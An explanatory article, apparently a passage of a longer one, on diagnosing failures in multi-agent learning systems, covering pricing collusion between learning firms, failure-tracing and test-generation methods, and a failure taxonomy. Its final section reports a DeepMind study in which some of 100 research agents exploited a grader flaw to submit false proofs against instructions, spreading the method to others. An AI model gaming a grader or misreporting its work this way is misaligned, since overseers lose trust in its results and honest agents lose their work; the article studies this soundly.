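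The engineer could test the explanation by keeping the market the same and training the critic less often. If the index then stayed near 0.35 in many seeds, frequent updates would be the likely cause. The engineer could also log the critic's estimates. With the study's profits and discount rate, no return can exceed about 11, so a higher estimate would confirm that the critic had diverged.

### Changing when firms set their prices

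The same study tested a remedy for the collusion itself. When the firms updated at separate random moments, once per unit of time on average, the index fell from 0.69 to 0.36. With a one-unit delay in seeing the rival's price, it fell to 0.28. Murthy and Pandey suggest that firms find it harder to respond to each other's price changes when they move at different times and act on old information.

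The baseline firms updated twice per unit of time, so this comparison changed both the frequency and the timing of updates. In the grid, the index was 0.40 with random updates at an average of two per unit and no delay, so most of the reduction remains when the frequency is the same.

The remedy is only partial, since prices stay above the competitive level. The researchers report that a delay of two units raised the index slightly, from 0.28 to 0.30, and consider whether very long delays work less well. With five seeds and standard deviations of about 0.1, a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance. The larger reductions are better supported because all six comparisons with the baseline were significant at the 1% level. But the study covers only two firms with identical average update rates, trained for 300 episodes. Firms that trained for longer might learn to collude despite the delays.

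A high price could mean that the firms have learned to punish a rival that undercuts them, or simply that they have failed to learn that undercutting pays. At the baseline's average price of 0.785, a firm could raise its profit by about 10% by cutting its price to 0.61, as long as its rival didn't react. Murthy and Pandey interpret the steady rise to a high price as a sign of reward and punishment. The engineer could test this directly with a partner swap, replacing one firm with a script that briefly cuts its price and then restores it. The rival is enforcing collusion if it cuts its own price in response and later restores it, and probably isn't if it never responds.

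In one condition, the researchers did intervene during the episode, by cutting demand to 40% of normal for ten units of time. Prices fell and did not recover before the episode ended. A uniform cut in demand doesn't change the most profitable price, so the firms had no reason to charge less. The price drop fits the researchers' view that the shock disrupted coordination, but it could also have happened because the firms were poorly trained to respond to the shock.

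### Finding the agent and the moment

Swapping partners becomes slow in large teams, so several researchers have looked for signals that narrow the search. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) try to find the first agent to fail. The first agent to trigger an alarm may not be the first to fail, because one agent's small error can have a larger effect on a more sensitive teammate.

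The method first slightly disturbs what each agent observes and measures how abruptly the policy's preferences change. It treats the first agent to move outside its normal range as the suspect. It then uses the critics to estimate how strongly each agent's actions affect the others, and follows the strongest amplifying influence back from the suspect. In one example, the researchers disturbed agent 3 between steps 5 and 8. Agent 1 triggered the alarm at step 7, but the method traced the problem back to agent 3.

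Across two environments and two learning algorithms, the full method identified the correct agent in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases. The first stage alone was right in 84.0% to 99.1%. When it wrongly identified an affected teammate, the second stage corrected the mistake 40.1% to 70.8% of the time.

The failures in these tests are easier to trace than most real ones. Shefin and colleagues caused every failure by making one agent choose bad actions, and their method assumes a single source. That assumption doesn't hold in the climbing game, where neither agent fails first, because each responds correctly to the other. The method also doesn't explain why the first agent failed. That agent might have a damaged policy, a broken sensor or a reward for the wrong behaviour, so an engineer would still need the other tests.

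The researchers also tested their estimates of influence by applying the same bad action at moments when the method predicted a strong effect on a teammate and at moments when it predicted a weak one. In a navigation task, the teammate remained unstable for longer after the predicted strong effect in 71.3% to 82.4% of pairs. In the combat game StarCraft II, the figures were 54.5% and 59.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

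*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents DisQ, a method for finding situations in which a team of Q-learning agents with a shared reward is likely to fail. Such agents should estimate about the same return from the same situation. DisQ takes each agent's highest action value and adds up the differences in this value between every pair of agents. If two agents' highest values are 10 and 4, the gap is 6. DisQ runs an episode from a starting position only if the gap there is among roughly the largest 10%.

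Gross and colleagues define a failure as an episode whose reward is in roughly the lowest 5% of episodes from random starts. In one game, a speaker tells a listener which landmark to visit. With separately trained networks, 11.4% of the starts that DisQ selected led to failure, compared with 5.0% of random starts. A genetic algorithm that searched for bad starting positions raised the failure rate to 10.8% without DisQ and 22.7% with it.

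The method has clear limits:

- In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, DisQ gave no improvement. Between 63% and 85% of failures never showed a large gap, at the start or later.
- In a navigation task with three agents and a shared network, the selected starts led to failure less often than random ones (3.4% against 5.0%).
- Poorly trained agents have unreliable value estimates. At several intermediate stages of training with a shared network, the selected starts again produced fewer failures than random ones.
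- In a two-agent version of the navigation task with separate networks, 59.5% of failures showed a large gap only after the episode had begun. DisQ checks only the start, so it would have missed them.

As Gross and colleagues acknowledge, a low reward also doesn't prove that coordination failed, because one agent may have acted badly. In the two-agent navigation task with separate networks, the agents collided in 47.6% of failures and in 21.7% of other episodes. Poor coordination is therefore more common among failures but doesn't account for all of them.

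Agents can also agree and still be wrong. In the climbing game, both learners expect 7 after settling on the poorer joint action, so their gap is zero. Two accurate agents can also disagree if they observe different things. For example, a robot that sees a blocked aisle should expect fewer deliveries than a teammate that doesn't. DisQ helps choose which situations to examine, but the diagnosis still depends on a feasibility witness and the other tests.

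### Testing an explanation on new tasks

An explanation based on one failed run can fit that run perfectly and still be wrong. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by building new tasks based on them. It studies language-model agents that write code, handle data and use other software, without training them.

Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet but never saves the report, and the proposed cause is that it stops once it has calculated the answer. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that also require a saved result but use different data or file formats, such as a task that queries a database. If the agent fails to save those results too, that supports the explanation. If it saves them every time, the original failure probably had more to do with that one task.

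Of 239 proposed explanations, 119 reached this test. The results were:

| Result on sibling tasks | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in none | 48 |
| Error recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| Error recurred in at least two thirds | 20 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Explanations that sound convincing often fail to predict what an agent will do next. But recurrence is a lenient test, because each agent typically had three attempts at a task and the error had to occur only once. An error that appears in 30% of attempts would occur at least once in two or more of three sibling tasks about 73% of the time. The sibling tasks also all keep the suspected trigger. To show that the trigger matters, an engineer would need matching tasks without it, since the agent might make the same mistake there.

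Huang and colleagues check their tasks for both environment-induced failure and reward exploitation. For each task, a reference solution must pass and an agent that does nothing must fail. A passing reference solution shows that the task can be solved, provided it works under the same limits as the agents. In nine environments where every tested agent had failed, the reference solutions all passed, so those tasks were solvable.

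These checks miss many faulty tasks. In 1,451 rounds of task building, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates, and a separate language-model reviewer rejected another 638 that had passed them. The most common problem, found in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. Neither the reference solution nor the inactive agent would use such a shortcut, so a task can be shown to be feasible and still reward the wrong behaviour.

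### Whether three classes are enough

These tests are useful only if the three classes cover every failure. The case that they do rests on three premises:

1. Either some available joint policy reaches the success level, or none does. If none does, the failure is environment-induced.
2. If one does, the training reward either favours it over what the agents are doing or doesn't. If it doesn't, the failure is reward exploitation.
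3. If the reward does favour it, the learners must have lost that policy or never found it. The failure is policy collapse.

Each step divides the remaining cases in two, so the scheme covers every case. But this holds only if "available", "favours" and "success" have fixed meanings, and hard cases make the meanings of all three less clear.

Limited observation affects the first premise. If warehouse robots can't reach the target because they see too little of the map, the failure is correctly classed as environment-induced, but that isn't enough to decide whether to widen the aisles or improve the sensors. Giving the robots a full map would show whether missing information is the obstacle. Success with the map wouldn't prove that the task is impossible without it, since the map may just make learning easier.

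The diagnosis also depends on the point from which the episode is assessed. If foragers start with enough food but deplete it beyond recovery, the failure is policy collapse when assessed from the start of the episode, but environment-induced when assessed from the point of no return. Under the first diagnosis, the engineer should retrain the foragers for future episodes, while under the second, the present group needs more food.

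Social dilemmas are the most serious problem for the second premise, because individual and group rewards favour different outcomes. Under the working definitions, a dilemma is policy collapse because the definitions use the group's reward. If they used each agent's own reward, cooperation would not count as favoured by the reward. Either way, the designers would have to change who benefits from cooperation, for example by giving each forager in a commons its own territory. An engineer should therefore record a dilemma separately, even if it formally counts as policy collapse.

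The second premise is also awkward to apply when two behaviours earn the same reward. Suppose foragers receive a point for each item they pick up, whether they eat it or leave it in a pile. If they leave it and starve, this counts as reward exploitation under the working definitions, although starving earns them no extra reward. The classification still leads to the right repair, because the reward needs correcting.

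Policy collapse can also hide a flawed reward. In the food-passing example, the reward favours honest foraging over aimless wandering, so the wanderers' failure is policy collapse. But once the engineer improves the learner, the foragers may learn the exploit instead of honest foraging. Every valid measurement of failure fits one of the three classes, but one repair may not be enough.

### A swarm that ran out of problems

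A swarm of research agents at Google DeepMind is harder to classify than any of these examples. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues posted their study of it on 3 September 2026, according to the technology site tbreak. Clark writes in *Import AI 472* that they asked 100 agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, ranging from simple exercises to open problems. All the agents used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could exchange messages and read one another's accepted proofs in a shared library. Their instructions forbade any attempt to bypass the checks.

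The swarm solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader that let false proofs pass. The method spread through the library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted solutions to the other 34 problems. Clark reports four groups of agents:

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
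| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused, and warned others or reported the flaw |
| Unaware | 62% | Continued to work on real proofs |

Each problem closed permanently after its first accepted submission, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. False proofs therefore took problems away from the other agents. A forum post by skybrian, *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, quotes the paper on the 62 unaware agents. When they finished reasoning and tried to submit a proof or find another problem, no problems were left. Some kept checking for new ones indefinitely, and others quit.

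The agents changed their behaviour because of what they read and remembered during the run, while the model's parameters stayed the same. Because there was no training, the working definitions apply only by analogy, with the grader's score in place of the training reward, and there are no old and new checkpoints to compare. The closest equivalent would be to restart an agent without its memory or library access and see whether it still used the flaw.

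For the group as a whole, the result looks like reward exploitation, because the grader's score was 71 out of 71 while only 37 proofs were genuine. Nobody knows how many of the other 34 problems the swarm could have solved. If the designers required 71 genuine proofs, the target may have been impossible, which would make the failure environment-induced. If they required 40, the failure would be reward exploitation as long as the swarm could have found at least three more genuine proofs.

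By contrast, no policy can help an honest agent at the end of the run if the other agents' behaviour is fixed, because no problems remain. Its failure is resource starvation caused by the exploit. If the engineer instead considers the whole run, the same agent might have succeeded by proving something sooner. The classification therefore depends on whose outcome the engineer measures, which agents' behaviour can change and when measurement begins.

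The rule that closed each problem also created something like a social dilemma. An honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and then lose the problem to a false one. Clark reports that some agents started submitting false proofs after this had happened to them repeatedly. For an agent maximizing only its own score, this was the better choice, even though it helped use up the problems available to everyone.

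Replacing the 14 agents that cheated might not prevent a recurrence, because the new agents would run on the same model, and The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs. Adding problems would only delay the shortage. At 34 problems in 27 minutes, another 100 would last about 80 minutes. Correcting the grader while leaving the pool, the agents and the library unchanged would be a more informative test. If the honest agents still had problems to work on at the end, the exploit caused the shortage. If they still proved none of the remaining problems, those problems may have been too hard for them.
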